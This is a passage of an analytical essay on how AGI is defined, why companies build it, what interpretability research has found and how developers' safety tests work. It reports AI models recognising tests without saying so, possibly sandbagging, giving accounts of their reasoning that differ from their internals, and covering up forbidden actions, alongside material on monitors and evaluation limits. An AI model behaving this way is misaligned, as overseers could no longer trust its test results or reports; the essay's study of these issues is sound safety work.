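Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, shows how much depends on the choice of definition. The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which human judges rate its work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 when it announced the model.

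Fable 5.2 is not AGI by the Charter's definition. "Most" work means more than half, and the model scores only 41.3%, even though the index is easier than the Charter in one respect, because an agent only has to match the professional, not outperform them. The index also leaves out work that people can't do remotely. If remote projects make up half the value of all work and the model can do none of the rest, its share of the whole economy would be 0.413 × 0.5, or about 21%, and even a perfect score would bring it only to 50%. If the Charter covers only computer work, the model is about nine percentage points short. Its score rose nearly 39 points in 13 months, so it might close that gap soon.

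It is less clear whether the model meets the profit condition. Fortune, reporting on Anthropic's securities filing, put its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $17 billion, a rate of $68 billion a year, but the company made an operating loss of $567 million, so it earned nothing that quarter towards the $100 billion. Those sales came from earlier models, since Fable 5.2 was released after the quarter ended. But the condition, as Willison quotes it, concerns the "ability to generate" profits. If Anthropic kept a fifth of its current revenue as profit, it would make $13.6 billion a year and pass $100 billion in a little over seven years, even if the model didn't improve. Investors who valued the company at $1.5 trillion in November presumably expect it to earn far more than $100 billion eventually. One could therefore argue that the model already meets the condition, based on expected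 profits, or that it doesn't, based on the company's accounts.

Fable 5.2 is an AGI on the Google DeepMind scale, since the lowest level requires only roughly the ability of an unskilled person, and Morris and colleagues thought that ChatGPT had reached it in 2023. Whether Fable 5.2 is also "Competent" is a close call. If its work were exactly as good as a typical professional's, judges should rate it at least as good about half the time, so 41.3% is a little low. We can't tell from the index whether it meets Legg's definition, because most people can't produce an architectural drawing or an animated film either.

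The same comparison is awkward for Brockman, who thought GPT-6 Astra might mark the arrival of AGI. Astra scores about 21% on the index, according to Anthropic's figures, so it matches professionals about half as often as a model that doesn't meet his own company's definition of AGI.

### Does a research goal need a definition?

OpenAI could reply that this is pedantry, because researchers often work for decades towards something they can't define. Biologists study life without agreeing on what counts as alive. Brockman and Sutskever started from the conjecture that launched the field of AI in the 1950s, that a machine could simulate every aspect of learning. The people who proposed it had no test for success, but they still founded a productive science. A fixed definition can even do harm, because a company committed to one benchmark will be tempted to train for it.

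This is a good defence of AGI as a direction for research, but it doesn't work for promises that depend on what the word means. OpenAI promised in its Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In November 2026 Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at about 65%. If he is right, Google DeepMind gets there first, and OpenAI considers it safety-conscious, the promise might already apply, though it might not under the Charter's stricter definition of AGI. OpenAI makes all of these judgements itself, and it still competes with Google.

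Developers can write usable definitions when they need them. When it released Astra, OpenAI also announced that the model was its first to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. Axios describes that level as the potential to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help, which is something testers can check. The definition also affected the release. OpenAI had slowed it to add safety tests, and gave the strongest hacking abilities only to a small group of trusted testers.

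### The reasons companies give

Companies usually say they are building AGI because it will benefit everyone. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It added that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough to influence how society handles AGI, so it had to be at the cutting edge. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, a 2023 profile of Anthropic, describes the same belief among the company's researchers, who thought they needed advanced models to study in order to learn how such models deceive people and how to stop it.

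Scientific discovery is the most concrete of the promised benefits. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggested that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. This reason has become more convincing as models have begun to produce new results. Astra, for example, helped improve a theorem about the gaps between prime numbers. But this is a reason to build AI that is good at science, and such AI doesn't need to be able to do most people's jobs. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold won its makers a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, though it can't do ordinary office tasks such as writing emails.

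Companies tend to present profit as a means to an end. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it expected to need "substantial resources", and training frontier models does cost billions. Their investors are more direct about wanting a return. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023, which came out in court, set a target return of $92 billion on its OpenAI investments, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). That was roughly seven times the $13 billion or so it had put in.

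National defence is a newer purpose. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all previously banned military uses and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. In an October 2025 statement, Amodei listed a $200 million agreement with the Department of War among the ways Anthropic works with the government. None of these companies had to rewrite its mission to do this, which suggests that a phrase like "benefits all of humanity" rules out little.

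### Public missions and private notes

OpenAI did rewrite its mission, though. In its US tax filing for 2023, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024 dropped both "safely" and the phrase about financial return. The new sentence is nearly the same as the one in the 2018 Charter, so the company may only have been making its wording consistent, and it still says elsewhere that it wants AGI to be safe. The phrase about financial return would have been harder to keep, given how the company's structure has changed. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, added a profit-making arm in 2019, and in October 2025 turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, which has a stated social purpose as well as shareholders. Microsoft held roughly 27% of it, worth about $135 billion. The nonprofit still controls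 the company.

Private documents help check whether the founders meant what they said in public, and a lawsuit made many of these documents available. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, left its board in 2018 and later sued, arguing that it had betrayed its charitable purpose. The earliest documents match the founders' public statements. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI has published, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

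By 2017 OpenAI's founders had decided that donations would not be enough. Musk's lawyers accused the other founders of secretly planning a for-profit company, and quoted Brockman's private notes from 6 November 2017: "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp" (a for-profit company with a social purpose). Two months earlier Shivon Zilis, a go-between, had told Musk that Brockman wanted to continue as a nonprofit. Brockman also wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reports that the judge cited these messages when she let the fraud claim go to trial. In the ruling, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), she wrote that the notes could be read to mean that Brockman intended to deceive.

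OpenAI responded by publishing longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which includes notes of a September 2017 call in which Musk himself talked about moving from a nonprofit to a "B-corp or C-corp or something". OpenAI argues that Brockman was weighing a promise to Musk and decided not to make it because he might have to break it. The full sentence about the lie fits that reading well, but it is harder to square with Brockman's expectation that, if they became a for-profit, Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". Both sides chose which passages to publish, so neither set is a fair sample of what the founders thought.

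Brockman was also thinking about personal gain. Bloomberg's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) quotes another 2017 entry: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He testified that his stake is now worth almost $30 billion. One line isn't enough to conclude that money was his main motive, but mission statements don't mention founders' personal gain.

The trial didn't settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. It reached that verdict in May 2026 after deliberating for two hours (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

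In OpenAI's published notes, the founders argue about money, legal form and above all control. Altman testified that the founders thought no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Nobody in the notes doubts that AGI is the goal or defines it more precisely than OpenAI did in public. So OpenAI probably isn't hiding a precise private target behind its vague public statements about AGI. The founders were less open about how they planned to pay for it.

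OpenAI's plan for profit has also changed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports Musk's testimony that the profit-making arm was supposed to have a limit and to disappear once OpenAI had "figured out" AGI. Musk was recalling this while suing the company, but the first Microsoft contract was similar in that commercial rights ended at AGI. Under the 2026 terms, reaching AGI no longer stops the payments.

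### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

A company that thinks its product might destroy humanity needs a better reason to build it than profit or even medicine. The one its leaders give most often is that somebody will build it anyway. Amodei's version in his interpretability essay is that progress in AI is "inexorable", but that people can choose the order in which things happen and how companies release them. "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it," he wrote. In January 2026 he called the transition to such AI "turbulent and inevitable", according to Axios. As a justification for a particular company, the argument needs four claims:

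1. Others will build very powerful AI whether or not this company does.
2. The company's taking part does not make the race much faster or more dangerous.
3. A company at the frontier can improve the outcome in ways that an outsider can't.
4. This company is more careful than the one that would take its place, and will stay that way.

The claim that others will build it is plausible for any one company, since at least five American developers are at or near the frontier and Chinese ones are not far behind. It is much less obvious for all of them together, because if each company carries on in the belief that the others will, that belief helps make the claim true. In July 2026 Amodei, Pachocki and more than 1,000 others signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that society may need the option to buy time, and that competition makes it hard for a company to slow down alone. OpenAI says it has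 discussed a pause with Anthropic and Google, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). People who believed that nothing could slow development would have no reason to hold such talks. Even Amodei's own essay allows for some delay, arguing that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of a year or two over China, and that they could spend part of it on making AI interpretable before going further.

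A company's effect on the race deserves more attention than it gets, because the argument for joining can fail on this point alone. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company wins and 15% if a careful one does. If the careful company joins and raises the chance of a careful winner by 30 percentage points, it reduces the risk by 0.3 × 5, or 1.5 points. But if its joining also makes everyone hurry, and that adds 2 points of risk whoever wins, the total risk rises by half a point. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show that a careful company isn't necessarily right to build the technology just because someone else will.

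Anthropic has some evidence that it can control its own direction. In a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, Amodei listed decisions that required sacrifices, including backing California's AI transparency law (SB 53), filtering aggressively for biological-weapons risks, delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to Chinese companies and clashing with the Department of War. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of the company, agrees that the sacrifices were substantial. But Calvin listed evidence that the company is speeding up, including $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on using AI to accelerate AI research, and a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". If that comment is right, every company that cares about safety has to race to be first.

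The strongest public attack on Anthropic's claim to be more careful came on 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the "MisAnthropic Statement", whose signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while it "races to build it first". They also accuse it of undercutting its own safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. Max Tegmark, a physicist who signed, says in The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) that the company warns of extinction in public but boasts to investors that self-improvement is its "competitive advantage". Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* lends this some support, reporting that Anthropic's share filing described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of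 Claude helps to build the next. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

The 1,000 signers include supporters of faster AI development, people who want to slow it down, and a co-founder of xAI, an Anthropic competitor, so their signatures can't all be counted as support for stopping. They agree that Anthropic doesn't deserve its reputation for safety. That undermines the claim that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, but it is little evidence about whether others would build the technology anyway. The statement also doesn't establish that a rival in Anthropic's place would have been safer, which is the comparison Amodei's argument depends on.

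One of the signatories' complaints concerns Anthropic's promise to pause development on its own if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while less careful ones went ahead, this "could result in a world that is less safe". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company now commits to holding back only when it is in the lead. Anthropic's reasoning may be correct, but the old promise named a situation in which the company would stop, and outsiders could have checked whether it did. Without that promise, they have fewer ways to tell whether a company is steering AI development or simply advancing it.

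## What study of models' internals has explained

Anthropic's researchers have said they need advanced models to study how such models deceive people. Interpretability is the most direct way to study these models, and its researchers have a great advantage over biologists. They can record every number inside a network while it runs, change any of those numbers and run it again, but working out what the numbers mean is hard.

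### How researchers look inside a model

A finished model's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next. Its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular text, change with every token. For each token the network keeps a running list of thousands of numbers, and every layer adds something to the list. Much of what a layer adds comes from its neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from the list, uses it to scale a fixed set of numbers called its output vector, and adds the result back:

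contribution of a neuron = activation × output vector

Researchers first hoped to match each neuron with one concept. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a lay guide to the field, recounts how they looked for a neuron that fired whenever the model processed something about cats, and concluded that none existed. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a combination of neurons. In the guide's toy example, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". The number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of neurons, from three pairs with three neurons to 499,500 with 1,000.

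To find the combinations, researchers trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activations as a short sum:

activations = strength A × direction A + strength B × direction B + … + error

The second network has millions of directions, called features, but its training penalises sums of many features, so it uses only a few for any one token. The error is whatever the sum fails to reproduce. Researchers read the passages in which a feature is strongest and label it accordingly, for example "rabbit" or "number ending in 9".

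Researchers then trace how features affect each other on one prompt. They calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one, which is roughly the earlier feature's strength multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. They draw the largest effects as a diagram that runs from the words of the prompt to the answer. This diagram is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, they suppress or strengthen a feature in that model and check whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

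### How Claude added 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) presents a set of these traces from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. In one, the researchers gave the model the sum 36 + 59 and found two chains of features operating in parallel.

One chain estimated the sum. Features for "add something near 57" fed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which fed into one for "the sum is near 92". The other chain dealt only with last digits. A feature for numbers ending in 9 led to one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which led to "the sum ends in 5". Neither chain is enough alone, but if the first narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

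When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. That method also gives 95, but the trace shows no sign that Claude used it. Inc. Russia's news summary of the work also notes that the model describes its strategies differently from what the researchers observed. One likely reason is that Claude learned to explain addition from text written by people, but learned to do addition by having its predictions corrected. A developer therefore can't find out how a model works just by asking it, even when the model has no reason to mislead anyone.

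The researchers got a cleaner test by intervening on Claude's features as it wrote a rhyming couplet. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second. Before Claude had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and the line ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The early activity therefore helped determine the whole line, even though the model produces only one token at a time.

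The same research explained one kind of mistake. According to Inc. Russia, Claude has a mechanism that by default declines to answer when it lacks information, and features for "known information" switch it off. When the researchers activated those features for something Claude had no information about, it made up an answer. This is a partial exception to Amodei's complaint that nobody can say why a model gets something wrong. It explains how an invented answer can get past the default refusal, but other invented answers may arise differently.

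### What the traces left out

These examples are some of the method's successes. Anthropic's researchers wrote that it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a fraction of what the model was doing. In a companion paper on methods, they replaced parts of a smaller research model with their learned features, and the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. To make the traces match the original model, the researchers had to add the missing part back as an error term, which affects the answer but has no label.

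The traces also did not explain attention, the part of the network that determines which earlier words the model draws on. They could show what the model did with a word but not why it drew on that word. Tracing a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort. At three hours per 50 words, a 10,000-word record of an AI agent's work would take 600 hours. AI systems now do much of the tracing, so it takes less human effort, but most published traces still cover short, well-defined problems.

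The features turned out to be less reliable than they had seemed. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams that mapped the same model got different results, and a feature labelled "God" might activate on any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. Researchers who used features for practical tasks such as detecting lies generally did no better than with simpler methods.

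### The return to single neurons

In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's own neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, and built a method for tracing circuits with neurons alone. Such a trace describes the network itself rather than an imperfect copy of it.

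The best-known version of the argument came in October from Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company. He had helped to establish the older view, partly through a famous neuron in an image model that fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he now argues that the field misread this evidence, because cat faces and car fronts are both V-shaped. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. In Cammarata's account, neurons pick up related meanings as they develop. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

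Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A neuron has two poles because its activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each separately. The share of neurons with one main job at each pole is therefore lower, and would be about 81% (0.9 × 0.9) if the poles were independent.

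Mowshowitz warns in *I Can See Everything* that the 90% isn't directly comparable with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret in 2023, though many readers compared them. The older figure came from a different model, GPT-2 XL, and a different scoring method. For a fairer comparison, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the rise from 1.7%, but a looser definition of "one meaning" could explain part of it. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata's definition is too loose and that several of his examples still mix meanings.

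Goodfire's follow-up study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested what descriptions of neurons could predict, to avoid arguments over definitions. AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. A judge model that read only a neuron's description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, because random text usually has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its activations with ones guessed from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The descriptions are informative, but they miss about a quarter of the effect even for strong activations, where they work best.

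Tigges and colleagues also found that deleting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run increased the model's loss by 2.9%, which they call a modest effect. But the loss is an average, so a small rise could hide greater damage to particular abilities. The weak activations are also the hardest to describe.

Anthropic research fellows Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in an open Meta model fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" both times. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were still spread across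 neurons, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many of them. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could interpret them.

These results make it much more plausible that people can interpret the parts of a large model, but they don't yet explain how the parts produce complicated behaviour. Nanda called Cammarata's work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", while an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon thought it might be a major moment in scientific history. Nanda's view is better supported for now, since even Cammarata calls the idea that interpreting neurons might be most of what the field needs highly speculative. The strongest results also come from open models. The pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, expects at least some of them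 to carry over to the leading companies' models but points out that outsiders can't check, because the companies keep their designs private.

### Translating activations into text

Another approach summarizes a model's activations as a whole instead of breaking them into parts. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* introduced a method that uses two language models to convert activations into ordinary English. The first reads a set of activations and writes a description, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Anthropic trains the pair together and rewards them when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about them.

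When Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a couplet, the text showed the model planning to end on "rabbit" before it reached that word. This agrees with the 2025 trace, which came from a different model and method, but the text took far less work to read than the trace.

The method's most important use so far has been to find things that a model represents but doesn't write down. In the audit before Opus 4.6's release, it found cases in which the model represented that it was being evaluated but didn't mention it. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that this happened on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified (a standard coding test), 16% of the time on safety tests that involve destructive coding, and in under 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. The low rate in real conversations is a useful check on false alarms, because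 a method that tended to report suspicion of a test where there was none should have done so there too, though these conversations differ from coding problems in many other ways.

But the reward depends on whether the second model can rebuild the activations, so a description could get the general subject right, include an invented detail and still score well. Anthropic reports that the descriptions grew more informative over training, which does not mean they are accurate. An investigator who reads "the model suspects a test" still needs to test this by changing the corresponding activations and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

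### Why Anthropic and Google DeepMind changed their goals

Google DeepMind's team was the first of the two to give up full explanation as its main aim. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (1 December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote that the team had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" over the previous year. They would instead choose problems that matter directly for making AGI go well, and measure progress by results on tasks they can test on today's models.

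Nanda explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that began with an example from Anthropic. During safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that it was probably being tested, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. Anthropic's researchers found directions in its activations that represented this suspicion and suppressed them. The model then behaved worse in some tests. The company had learned something important about its tests without needing a map of the whole network.

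Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later, on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had long focused on fully understanding models by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also continues some basic research, but this describes models at several levels of detail, not only in terms of their smallest parts.

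Part of the reason was that a complete account had proved hard to reach, while translation into text was going well. Lindsey puts at least as much weight on urgency. Developers have relied on reading what models write as they reason, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic's investigators want to know what was happening inside them when they did.

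Both teams ended up with nearly the same policy, though Google DeepMind's stated reasons were more about choosing problems on which it could measure progress, and Anthropic's were more about urgent problems. Neither concluded that full understanding is impossible. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which Lindsey and Nanda co-authored, had already set out a long agenda for the field, so both men knew how much was left to do. Just weeks before Anthropic's team announced that it had moved on from the original goal, Cammarata declared that goal far more reachable than people thought. If he is right, the large companies may have changed course too early, but a company that releases a new model every few months can't wait to find out.

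Lindsey writes that Anthropic already monitors its deployed models with systems based on the newer tools, but that the tools aren't reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. He also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", meaning that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team wants to predict such effects but can't yet do so dependably. Amodei had hoped that interpretability would reliably detect most problems by 2027, which was less than a month away when Lindsey wrote.

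### Are partial explanations enough?

Studying even a limited set of neurons can help answer some safety questions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget dangerous material, in this case about hacking. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A developer who relied on the model's wrong answers would have believed the knowledge was gone, but the study of neurons cast doubt on that. Shone and Dunlap also found that studying neurons helped an auditor discover behaviours that someone had deliberately trained into a model and hidden.

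Other methods sometimes answer such questions better than examining a model's internals. In the same study, neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than ordinary classifiers trained on labelled examples. Such a classifier explains nothing, but it may work better for a company that only wants to block harmful requests.

Partial explanations may not be enough, because they could miss the dangerous part of a model. Nanda gives a deliberately silly example in the Hindustan Times article, where a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. Someone who had labelled both neurons correctly would see nothing wrong. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, which form more than a trillion pairs. Researchers don't need to check every pair, because most neurons are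 inactive or nearly so on any given text, but they need a way to know which combinations to look for.

Cammarata answers that understanding compounds, as in a crossword, where each solved clue makes the next one easier. On this view, understanding a whole network may be simpler than picking out one vague concept such as deception. Goodfire's results make the idea worth testing, and AI agents can now run far more experiments than people could. But researchers have no equivalent of the crossword's grid to show what is left to solve, so they can't tell whether the unexplained part of a language model is unimportant detail or would matter in an emergency.

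A company therefore needs to understand less of a model to report that it found something than to report that nothing is there. If Anthropic suppresses a model's suspicion that it is being tested and the model starts to misbehave, Anthropic has learned something real, however little it knows about the rest of the network. To say that the model has no hidden aim, Anthropic would have to account for the rest as well. Even by Cammarata's optimistic figures, 2% to 4% of the poles in Qwen3-32B remain unexplained, which is between 65,000 and 130,000 poles, and the leading companies sell much larger models.

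## What developers' own tests and risk reports establish

Similarly, tests can more easily show that a model can do a task than that it can't. One success is enough to show that it can, but a model that fails a hundred times may only have needed better instructions or more tries. Yet developers' most important claims before a release are about what a model can't do yet, such as replace the company's own researchers or help a skilled team design a new biological weapon.

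### From a threat to a verdict

Developers organise these decisions around capability thresholds, levels of ability at which their own policies, or a law, require stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model with "CB-1" capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A "CB-2" model could do the job of the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons.

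Anthropic can't test for CB-2 directly, since that would mean trying to develop a weapon, so it uses safer tasks that call for similar skills. For Mythos 5.1, these included designing RNA sequences and predicting how well altered shells of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, would package their cargo. Developers often pick tasks that are easier than the real threat and set a score for each in advance. If a model scores below that on the easier tasks, it presumably can't manage the real one, and the developer can rule out that it has reached the threshold. Google DeepMind adopted a similar approach, called "early warning evaluations", in its 2024 safety framework.

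The testers then try to get the best performance out of the model by giving it tools, time and repeated attempts, which researchers call elicitation. Ordinary Claude models would refuse many of the biology tasks, so Anthropic also trains a variant of each model that refuses less often. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), these variants help the company estimate how much harm someone could do after stealing the model or getting past its safeguards.

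Finally, staff compare the results with the threshold and write up the argument. A system card covers one new model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also requires a periodic risk report, in which the company assesses the abilities of all its models, including those it uses only internally, together with its safeguards. A model can therefore exceed a threshold while the company rates the risk as low. In February Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", even though Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, had extensive knowledge of biology and chemistry.

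### What a low score can miss

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in every 1,000 attempts. A team that runs 100 attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing no successes (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). A criminal who runs 10,000 attempts, and has an easy way to check which ones worked, can expect about ten. The team's result, though correct for 100 attempts, would be a poor guide to what the criminal could do.

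Testers can also examine the wrong version of a model. When Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, some people argued that it was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI, a research group, found that some of the scores they relied on came from an early internal version, which was close to GPT-5.5. Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute and others showed that the April version was much stronger.

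A third possibility is that the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic looked for this in the variant of Opus 4.6 that refuses less often and found no clear evidence of it. The company thought sandbagging very unlikely but acknowledged that it is difficult to test for directly in many fields.

High scores are better evidence, but only of the ability the test measures. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that a variant without safeguards had scored in the range the company associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. The task was to run an online influence campaign. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. The second reason is a good one, since a model that can persuade a computer program may not be able to persuade a voter. But Anthropic knew the targets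 were simulated when it chose the test. A test offers little protection if the company discounts it only after a model does well on it. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) predicts that when a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will find some way around the threshold.

### When tests run out

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer reveals their limits or the differences between them. If one model solves 97 of 100 tasks and its successor solves 99, the successor might be slightly better or vastly better, and only harder tasks could show which. Anthropic's risk report listed five sources of evidence on whether Opus 4.6 could automate AI research, and by February 2026 much of that evidence was saturated.

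| Evidence | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 | How far it helps to rule out automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 21.24 of 45 solved on average | A little: the model failed about half, but fixing bugs is only part of research |
| First internal set of AI research tasks | At or near saturation on most tasks | Hardly at all |
| Second internal set of AI research tasks | 0.613, against a rule-out line of 0.6 | No longer: the model passed the line |
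| Survey of 16 technical staff | Nobody thought the model met the threshold, by Anthropic's count | This became the main argument |
| Tracking how fast models improve | Roughly steady progress | A little: Anthropic had "low confidence" in the estimate |

The person who designed the second set of tasks had chosen a threshold of 0.6, below which a model was presumably not equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, so Anthropic could no longer use the test to argue that the model was below that level. Anthropic did not have to conclude that the model had reached it, because real research involves much more than the tasks in the set.

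Developers can write harder tests. For its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic used one called CoBench, in which a model has to find the root cause of real problems that the company's staff had already solved. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably. Mowshowitz reports scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for the later Mythos 5, and 62.8% for Model 2, a stronger model that Anthropic uses internally. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

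Models could therefore still score higher on CoBench, and its tasks came from real work. But the 85% threshold is again a matter of judgement, and Model 2 scored only 22 points below it. Leaving out tasks that Mythos Preview did reliably should also have lowered its score relative to other models, yet it still beat Mythos 5. The scores may therefore be only a rough guide to small differences between models.

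Anthropic has also been slow to introduce new biology tests. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the company's CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.1, noted that Anthropic had introduced its newest automated test for that threshold in May, with Claude Opus 4.8. MCNAIR urged Anthropic to develop new tests with outsiders, run more tests with human participants and commission independent risk assessments. According to AiNews, when Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in early 2026, it listed the difficulty of telling when a model has crossed a threshold among the main lessons of the previous two and a half years.

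### When the model recognises the test

Harder questions don't solve the problem of evaluation awareness. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, as the study of Opus 4.6's activations found.

How often a model mentions being tested can be a misleading measure of how often it recognises a test. In February Anthropic reported that a variant of Opus 4.6 that refuses less often also mentioned being tested less often. The company expected both versions to recognise tests at a similar "low but nontrivial rate", and thought the variant mentioned testing less because Claude usually brings it up when refusing.

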